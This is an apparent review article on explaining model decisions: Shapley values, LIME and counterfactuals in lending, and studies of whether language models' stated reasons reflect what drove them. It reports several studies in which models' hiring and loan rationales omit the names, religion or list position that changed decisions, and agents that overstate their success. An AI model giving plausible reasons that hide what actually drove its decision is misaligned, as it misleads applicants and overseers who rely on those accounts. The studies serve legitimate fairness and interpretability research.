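Both models predict 17% on average. For an applicant with both a recent move and a low income, model A predicts 30%. Its average prediction is 21% when only the move is fixed and 24% when only the low income is fixed. The move therefore adds 4 points if it comes first (from 17 to 21) and 6 if it comes second (from 24 to 30), so its Shapley value is the average, 5. Low income adds 7 or 9 points, so its value is 8. Together, the two values account for the 13 points between 17% and 30%.

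These values are correct but easy to misread. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 20%. Model A gives the same applicant 18% without the move, so the bank would have approved the loan. A reader who subtracted 5 from 30 would get 25% and wrongly conclude that the move made no difference to the decision. Model B has the same Shapley values for this applicant but predicts 21% without the move, so the bank would still have refused. Nobody could tell from the Shapley values alone whether the move changed the decision.

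The values also depend on the comparison group. If the bank compared the applicant only with people who had neither problem, the values under model A would be 8 and 14 instead of 5 and 8.

A counterfactual explanation would instead tell the applicant that, under model A, the bank would have approved the loan if they hadn't moved. Anyone who can run the model can check this, but the explanation covers only one altered application. A higher income would also have reversed the decision, but an applicant given only the first explanation wouldn't know that.

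### When attributions are no better than guessing

Other models can have the same problem as models A and B. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods, including SHAP, whose values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and which treat each term of an additive model separately. It proves that if a model can be as flexible as an ordinary neural network, someone who sees only these values can't be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. An input can have a positive value even though raising it would lower the output, and a value of zero even though the model uses it.

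People do make these inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem describes a worst case, and the values are reliable for linear models, but the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model many times on inputs altered to test it. For example, a reviewer can test whether a house move matters by removing it from a thousand applications and counting how many decisions change.

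### Conflicting explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods for explaining a model's predictions afterwards, for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy made a loan refusal more likely and another in which it made refusal less likely.

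The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. Some conflict is expected, because LIME measures the slope of the model's output near one applicant, while a Shapley value measures a feature's share of the difference between that applicant's output and the average. Both can be right, but a loan officer who treats either as "the reason" for a refusal will get a different reason from each.

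The reasons given for a decision can also change when a bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed changed which input SHAP ranked as most important in 68% of 77 public datasets. The paper proves that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking for a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It says a compliance report that names income as the main reason for a refusal is like a coin flip. That comparison goes too far if the report is about the model the bank used, because SHAP may describe each version of the model correctly. But the instability, which comes from underspecification, is a good reason not to treat the top-ranked input as a fact about who repays loans.

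### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

Explanations have a reputation for exposing the shortcuts a model uses, but the people examining them have often known which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the shortcut is unknown, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used image models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to every image of one category so that the model would learn to use it. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images made the model reclassify more than 85% of them into that category.

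They tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that influenced the output. Concept tests measure how strongly a category's score responds to a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with examples. Training-image rankings list the training images that most affected an output.

Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it, but they tended to do so even when the model didn't use the tag. Concept tests detected the tag and the stripe, but only if the user thought to test for them. Neither method reliably detected the blur.

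The harder test used images without the shortcut, as when an engineer receives a finished model and doesn't know that tags are a problem. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the explanations did not reliably reveal the shortcut, though their numbers are a little ambiguous. On hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods produced maps for the faulty model that were only weakly similar to the normal model's maps by the researchers' own scale (0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical). The maps did differ, but an engineer would have had no normal model to compare with and no tag in the image to notice.

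In a user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
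|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. This helped somewhat, but a 3 means people were undecided. Only people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the faulty model. Training images made people equally doubtful about the normal model.

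Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to identify a model's group from its explanations, and tested it on models it hadn't seen, where guessing would be right half the time. On one set of simple synthetic images, the classifier using heatmaps was right 99% to 100% of the time, and at least 98% of the time for images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to its associated category. On another set, its accuracy with heatmaps was 72% to 83%.

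This shows that a shortcut leaves traces throughout a model's explanations. But the classifier was trained on 70 models with the same shortcut it was meant to detect, so the shortcut was unknown only to a person looking at the heatmaps. A hospital with one model and no list of its shortcuts couldn't train such a classifier.

More recent work on sound avoids part of this problem by searching explanations for recurring concepts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and models learned to rely on four of them. The method clearly identified three of the four and raised no false alarms. For the fourth, wind, it found only "a continuous sound". This is encouraging, although five planted sounds are a small test and real shortcuts may be less distinct.

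None of these experiments used LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals on loan data. Tabular data makes the search easier, because a reviewer at least has a list of inputs to check.

### The best case for explanations

Selbæk and Hammer provide the strongest evidence in favour of these methods. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, people should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from that explanation. For SHAP, they calculated SHAP values for many training cases, plotted them against the values of each input, and averaged the points into one curve per input. To predict a new case, they read each input's SHAP value from its curve and added up the results.

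The predictor rebuilt from SHAP reached an average AUC of 0.895 and the one rebuilt from LIME 0.845, against 0.917 for the opaque models and 0.900 for the additive model. SHAP therefore conveyed nearly as much about the outcome as the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that this favours keeping the opaque model, since its owner gains accuracy and loses little of the information a transparent model would have provided. Their result also weakens Rudin's objection that a simplified explanation must sometimes be wrong, because on average the errors reduced predictive performance only slightly.

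Averages are less reassuring for someone who cares about downside risk. Selbæk and Hammer compared the rebuilt predictions with the opaque models' own outputs and found that the SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation and the LIME curves for 54%. Much of what separate curves leave out is interactions between inputs. The researchers point out that an additive model loses the same information, but the opaque model can still act on it. If a bank's opaque model rejects recent movers only when they are also self-employed, separate curves for the two inputs won't show this.

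The AUC figures come from eight datasets on subjects such as spam, wine and heart disease. Selbæk and Hammer left out a credit dataset because most of its inputs had only two values, which makes different kinds of curve impossible to tell apart.

They also tested five established measures of explanation quality by damaging explanations. Two of the measures, which give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, scored the intact version higher only about a third of the time. A bank that chose explanations for being short and clear could end up with the worse ones.

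### Contesting a decision

Someone who receives an explanation may want to accept the decision and change something before applying again, or to argue that the decision was wrong. Counterfactual explanations suit reapplying fairly well, but two papers from 2026 find them much weaker for contesting a decision.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider an applicant whose LIME explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would improve the chance of approval. That seems backwards, and the applicant may well have found a real mistake. But the mistake could be that the model is too generous to people who ask for more, in which case it may have been right to refuse this applicant. Even if the applicant's common sense is correct, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model is wrong about somebody like the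 applicant. The researchers prove similar results for counterfactuals and anchors.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision:

- The bank used wrong information, and correcting it changes the result.
- The applicant has relevant evidence that the model didn't consider. A student accused of cheating, for instance, might produce earlier drafts.
- Equally good models disagree about the applicant.

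The third kind uses the Rashomon set. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally defensible models, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 models are wrong, so a bank that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one. This disagreement is a good reason to review the refusal, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, since the 30 approvals may be the mistakes.

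In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) judge an explanation by whether it gives someone enough evidence to demand a review, a lower standard than enough evidence to win it. Counterfactuals can sometimes meet this standard. If changing only an applicant's race would have led to a job interview, the applicant has strong grounds for complaint, even if more work experience would also have led to one.

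Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject an applicant who is neither white nor male, and still reject them if either fact alone changed, but accept them if both did. With ten characteristics that should not affect the decision, each with one alternative value, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check. An employer can also mislead applicants by showing them only the true counterfactuals that suit it, a practice known as explanation hacking.

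| Error | Can an explanation expose it? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has the wrong income on file | Only if the explanation happens to mention income | Show applicants their data |
| Race or sex changes the decision | Yes, if someone tests that change | Let applicants try their own changes |
| A general pattern doesn't fit this person | Sometimes, if the person knows why | Accept further evidence |
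| An important fact isn't among the inputs | No | Accept further evidence |
| Equally good models disagree | No, because it describes only one model | Compare several models |

Huang and Grote illustrate the third row with a vegan whom a model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. A counterfactual shows that the rating depended on the diet, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron in the body, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue doesn't apply. But the patient would need to know a good deal about nutrition and blood disorders to make this argument.

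They propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the field. This would cost more than sending everyone one automatic explanation, and organisations would have to limit the number of questions to protect private data and keep outsiders from copying the model.

Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual confirmed by running the model.

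### Explanations of out-of-scope cases

Selbæk and Hammer tested their rebuilt predictors on random samples of the same data, so their results don't show how well explanations describe a model's treatment of out-of-scope cases. One of their side experiments suggests this could be a problem. They made artificial data with very closely related inputs and drew curves by changing one input at a time, which creates combinations that almost never occur in the data. The curves accounted for 89% of the variation in the outputs of boosted trees, but only 54% for a neural network. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that neural networks give more extreme outputs for unfamiliar combinations.

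Explanations can still help a reviewer decide what to test. If SHAP values show that a lending model relies heavily on years with the current employer, the reviewer has a reason to check how it treats freelancers, who have no employer. But the explanation alone doesn't rule out any severe errors among them, so the reviewer can't lower the ceiling on those errors without results from a random sample of real freelancers. If no freelancer has applied yet, the reviewer can test the model on invented applications, but will have no repayment records to show whether its decisions were right.

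## Can a language model's account of its own decision be relied on?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals explain a model from the outside, but a large language model can also write its own explanation. If an employer asks one whether to interview a candidate and why, it will return a decision and a fluent paragraph about the candidate's experience. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

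The reasons a language model gives for a decision may not be what caused it. The model generates text piece by piece, and everything in the prompt can influence each piece, including the name at the top of a résumé. The model has also learned from human writing what a sensible rejection looks like, so it can produce one whatever caused the decision. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, but may still leave out something important.

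*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A prompt asked a small model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and its reasoning said the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it only 4 times in 30. The show's fame may have helped, but the reasoning left out its position in the list, which mattered most.

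Researchers test hiring and lending models by changing one detail, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the stated reasons mention that detail. A single changed decision is weak evidence that the detail mattered, because a language model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Suppose a tester submits each of 1,000 résumés under two names, and the interview decision differs for 80 of them. If the name had no effect, about 40 of the differences should favour each name. If 60 favour one name and 20 the other, the name has shifted the interview rate by four percentage points.

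### Sixty-three résumés

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran this test on real résumés from IT workers, varying the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Every prompt told the models not to discriminate. In a simple test, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men,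 even after the researchers deleted all the diversity-related phrases from the company description.

The researchers searched the justifications of three commercial models for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 points higher. Changing the demographic signal changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

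In one case, a model assessed the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times, it praised the candidate's long IT experience and noted a military background and a résumé format that needed polish. It judged Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview "despite some format issues", but gave the format and the military background as reasons for rejecting Baker. Either assessment would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that one.

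Some of the 63 changes were probably due to chance, so race or gender may not have decided every case. But chance doesn't explain a gap of 10 points, and none of the reasons given in the 63 cases mentioned race or gender. The sample is small, though, so by the rule of three the true rate of mentions could be as high as about 5%.

Asking a model for reasons might make its decisions fairer even if the reasons are incomplete. Karvonen and Marks found some support for this. With a company description alone, commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they had to reason first. But the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to be highly selective.

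In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found no reliable benefit from asking models for a short rationale. They tested 18 models on 4,100 artificial résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, but most listed languages, hobbies and activities that hinted at ethnicity and gender. In head-to-head comparisons, asking for a rationale raised the average gap between the most and least favoured groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points. Some models improved and others got worse, so the increase may be due to chance. The models tended to favour résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men, so an employer can't assume that bias will favour the same groups everywhere.

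### An automated search for unmentioned influences

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. Their program gives a language model 30 sample applications and prompts it to list details that might affect a decision. For many applications, the program then writes two versions, one that adds or strengthens a detail and one that removes or weakens it, and submits both to the model under test.

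The program reports an unmentioned influence if a detail passes two tests. Acceptance rates for the two versions must differ by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of details tested. The model must also cite the detail in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed:

$$\frac{\text{changed decisions whose reasons cite the detail}}{\text{all changed decisions}} \le 0.3$$

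Simply repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing the fact as irrelevant does.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The models were Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the influences they found that the models did not mention.

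| Decision | Who or what the models favoured | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Names associated with Black candidates | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish language ability | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
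| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions more often, by 3.7 percentage points, which is about 90 extra approvals across 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only in one sentence about religion, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

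A model's mention of a detail is not much reassurance either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models. It cited one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions it sometimes described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study counts that as a mention, so it leaves the detail off its list of unmentioned factors even if the detail changed decisions. A lender who believed the statement could be badly misled.

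The search seems fairly reliable at finding influences that a model doesn't mention. When the researchers instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly, the program caught 34, and it correctly left out all 40 that the model stated openly. The language model that checked for mentions agreed with human judges 84% of the time. When it was wrong, it had mostly reported mentions that the humans didn't see, which would make the program miss influences.

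About a third of the effects are uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals include zero. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended detail, a problem that led the researchers to discard 42% of the details they had planned to test. An unmentioned influence isn't necessarily unfair, and the program can find only influences that a person or a model has proposed. Developers have since released newer models, so a lender should treat these figures as a reason to test its own model.

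### Do the reasons help predict other decisions?

An incomplete explanation can still help people predict how a model will behave. Researchers measure this as simulatability, or how well an observer given an explanation can predict what the model will do on a new or altered input. The observer first sees a case and the model's decision on it, then predicts the model's decision on an altered version of the case. The observer predicts again after seeing the model's explanation, and the researchers run the model on the altered case to check both predictions.

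Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they add 6 of the 20 possible points, a gain of 30%.

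Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the tasks were yes-or-no predictions from short records, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 or has heart disease. In these tasks, each pair consisted of two records from the same data that differed in one or two facts. Five language models acted as observers, predicting a model's answer to the second case with and without its explanation of the first. Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

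This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information, but some were badly wrong. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to the principle it had cited.

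Much of the benefit also doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced the GPT-5 models' own explanations with explanations from other companies' models that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Apparently, any sensible argument for an answer helps an observer guess what similar models will do next.

These results are compatible with the hiring studies. If race changes 4 decisions in 100, an explanation that never mentions race can still predict the other 96 well. Average simulatability is therefore a poor test for a small but systematic bias.

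### Why do the studies disagree?

Three other studies from 2026 gave quite different results. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy at predicting answers by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. When 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4% but their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, which is a bad combination for anyone who has to approve a model's decisions.

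*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) tested how well an observer could predict three small models' answers to questions about a passage of text. Explanations written after the answer raised the observer's accuracy by about 3 to 4 points, while reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24. Most of the larger gain came from information about the passage rather than about the model. One model's reasoning added 24 points when the observer predicted that model's answers and about 18 when the observer predicted the other two models' answers.

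The August study by Karvonen and colleagues examined unexpected behaviour in response to open-ended prompts, most of them from real users. An AI investigator edited each prompt and ran the model many times to find which edits changed the behaviour. Observers then had to predict the edits' effects. The models' own explanations didn't help any of the five observers. After the researchers trained the models on verified explanations, the new explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

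| Study | Task | Observer | Change in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, January | General knowledge | Language models | About +15 to +30 points |
| Hong and Roth, January | General knowledge | 28 people | +2 points |
| Mayne and colleagues, February | Mostly short records | Language models | +4 to +11 points |
| Hong and Roth, June | Questions about a passage | Language model | +3 to +4 (written after), +18 to +24 (before) |
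| Karvonen and colleagues, August | Unexpected behaviour | Language models | No improvement without training |

The task probably accounts for much of the difference. A short record contains perhaps ten facts, so an observer can use an explanation that names two of them to work out where to look. A long conversation has many more possible causes, and the August study was designed to find behaviour that was hard to explain. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this as one reason their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' result.

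The effect of an explanation also depends on how well the observer can already predict the model. A weak observer has more room to improve, while a strong one may already predict well, so a persuasive but wrong explanation could reduce the strong observer's accuracy more.

In the January study, explanations helped people when the altered question depended on something the explanation had mentioned. They helped less when the altered question was nearly the same as the original, because people could already guess the answer, or when it added a condition the explanation didn't cover.

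The study by Mayne and colleagues is the closest of these to lending. But its altered records came from the same data and were very similar to the originals, so it provides little evidence about out-of-scope cases. The researchers also warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

### Reading and editing the model's internals

If a model's words leave out a cause, its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text, might reveal it. In the August study, Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate another model's activations into readable descriptions. None of the tools helped Claude predict the effects of edits better than it could by reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the detail and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

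Editing activations worked better in the 2025 hiring study. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction $\mathbf{u}$ associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model screened résumés, they moved each activation $\mathbf{v}$ to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction:

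$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

This typically cut the differences in interview rates to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was the candidate's college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. In the realistic setting, it also raised one model's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%, so an employer would need to check whether the extra candidates were qualified.

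Someone has to choose which characteristic the method neutralises, so it wouldn't remove a bias nobody had noticed, such as a preference for formal writing. The method also requires a copy of the model's weights and control over its calculations, which is why the researchers edited only the open-weight models. An employer who rents a commercial model over the internet usually has neither, but can still submit the same résumé under two names to check whether the name affects the result.

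## Can failures be predicted without explaining the model?

An employer who rents a commercial model can record which outputs turned out to be right, even though it can't edit the model's activations. With enough records, the employer can train a second model to predict when the first will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the first model the base system and the second a validity predictor, which estimates the chance that the base system will succeed on a case. The predictor doesn't have to reproduce or explain the base system's output.

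A validity predictor can use information that the base system never receives, such as whether other models failed on similar cases. If it runs before the base system, the employer can skip cases that will probably go wrong. Running it afterwards makes prediction easier because it can also use the base system's output. A person can also act as a validity predictor, as can the base system itself if it outputs a confidence estimate.

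*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment with four versions of GPT-3, an early language model, on data-tidying tasks. The models' own confidence predicted whether their answers would be correct slightly better than a small separate predictor did (Brier scores of 0.096 to 0.122 against 0.125 to 0.144, where lower is better), but it required running GPT-3 on every case. Rejecting every case to which the separate predictor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.2% across all cases to 69.2% among those that remained.

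A model's predictions of its own success can also be badly wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some AI agents succeeded at 22% of their tasks but predicted a success rate of 77%. The predictions were best calibrated when the prompt told the agents to look for bugs.

### When the less accurate model is safer

A model that always fails is predictable but useless, and even a simple model's failures can be hard to predict. Suppose a bank's model approves every loan applicant. Its decisions are easy to explain and predict. But to predict which approvals will be mistakes, the bank would have to work out who will repay, which is the problem the model was supposed to solve.

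A bank therefore has to weigh how often a model succeeds against how predictable its failures are. Suppose it tests two lending models on the same 10,000 applications. Model A makes 500 errors, and the bank cannot predict them with any method it tries. Model B makes 800, but 760 of them are among the 1,500 self-employed applicants. The bank's staff have time to decide 1,500 applications themselves. With model B, they can take the self-employed applicants, but with model A they can only choose 1,500 at random.

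| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the model decides everything | 500 | 800 |
| Model's errors if staff decide 1,500 cases | about 425 | 40 |
| Error rate on the 8,500 automated cases | 5% | 0.5% |

Staff make errors too, but model B with staff still beats model A alone if the staff are wrong about fewer than 460 of the 1,500 self-employed applicants (about 31%).

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the conditions in which a system should work its validity envelope. Formally, this is the largest part $\mathcal{E}'$ of the cases for which

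$$\mathbb{V}(\hat{p},\mathcal{E}') \ge \omega \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}'}\big[S(\hat{p},v)\big] \le \sigma$$

Here $\mathbb{V}$ is the average validity that the predictor $\hat{p}$ forecasts, and $\omega$ is the level the user requires. $S$ is the penalty for wrong forecasts, and its average must be at most $\sigma$. If the bank requires 99% accuracy, model B's envelope covers at least 85% of applications. Model A has no envelope at that level, because the bank can't identify any group for which the model is right more than 95% of the time.

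### How much can the bank automate?

Real predictors rarely separate good cases from bad ones so neatly. They give each case a probability of success, and the bank has to choose a cut-off. An accuracy-rejection curve shows the effect of each cut-off by plotting the model's accuracy on the remaining cases against the share rejected. To draw one, the bank ranks the test cases by their probability of success, rejects the lowest-ranked share, measures the model's accuracy on the rest, and repeats this for every share.

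The figures below are for an invented set of 1,000 cases.

| Forecast chance of success | Cases | Errors | Error rate if the bank automates this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 99% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 95–99% | 300 | 9 | 1.6% |
| 80–95% | 200 | 24 | 3.9% |
| Under 80% | 100 | 45 | 8.0% |

A bank that tolerates errors in 2% of automated decisions finds where the curve first reaches 98% accuracy. It can automate a little over 70% of cases and must send the rest elsewhere. With a 4% error tolerance, it could automate about 90% of cases, and with a 0.5% tolerance, only 40%.

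The tolerated error rate is an average over all the cases the bank automates. Automating 900 cases instead of 700 raises the overall error rate to only 3.9%, but the rate among the 200 added applicants is 12%. A bank that cares about downside risk should check the error rate in the last group it automates as well as the overall rate, and should draw a separate curve for severe errors.

The curve can also help a bank compare predictors. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) reduces it to one number, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. The calculation only covers rejecting up to half the cases, because rejecting more would be impractical for most users.

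*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark by Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, applies these curves to language models. The researchers paired 41 models with simple validity predictors that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the text of a question. They trained the predictors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They tested them on the rest and on BIG-Bench Hard, which was not used in training.

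The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions a pair can keep while meeting a required accuracy. The best pairs did well at 80% accuracy, but the share was much smaller at 90% and 95%, and lower still on BIG-Bench Hard. Newer models make fewer errors and better predictors are possible, so these results probably understate what a bank could achieve today. But a lender may well require at least 90% accuracy, and the share had already dropped significantly at that level.

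The best pairs consistently included a model with high average accuracy, so a case like model B, where the less accurate model is the better choice, may be unusual. The pairs that did best on PredictaBoard's familiar questions were not the best on the unfamiliar ones. The ranking of pairs also changed with the required accuracy, so a bank should compare pairs at the error rate it intends to tolerate.

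### Rating what each question demands

Embeddings capture what a question is about, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates questions on 18 demands. Eleven are general abilities, such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, and each step up means very roughly a tenth as many people could answer.

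GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 900. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They defined a model's ability on each of the 18 scales as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. These abilities form the model's profile. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, and the profile shows which ability is too low. This explains the failure in terms of the task, without anyone looking inside the network.

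To make precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each language model, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a random forest that used embeddings and with a fine-tuned language model that read the question itself. The table gives each predictor's average AUC for telling successes from failures, with more weight given to more accurate language models.

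| Test questions | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings did no better than the fine-tuned predictor on familiar tasks, but they did better on new ones. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training took four seconds per language model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned predictor. The forecasts stayed fairly well calibrated, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

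*Nature* published a later version in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Microsoft's summary of the method, *ADeLe*, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This may be a loose restatement of the AUC of 0.88 that the 2025 version reports for GPT-4o, but AUC is a different measure from accuracy, and that result is for familiar tasks. Another extension, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), recalibrates the scales using data on how often people answer questions correctly.

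### Tendencies as well as abilities

A capable model can still fail because of how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) added such tendencies, called propensities, to the forecasts. More ability never makes a model perform worse, but too much or too little of a propensity can. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average ($15), but a very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500.

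The researchers therefore gave each question an ideal band, from $b_l$ to $b_u$:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the model's propensity, $a$ sets how sharply success falls off outside the band, and $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. If $b_u$ is infinite, the propensity can never be too strong, and the formula becomes the standard one for an ability.

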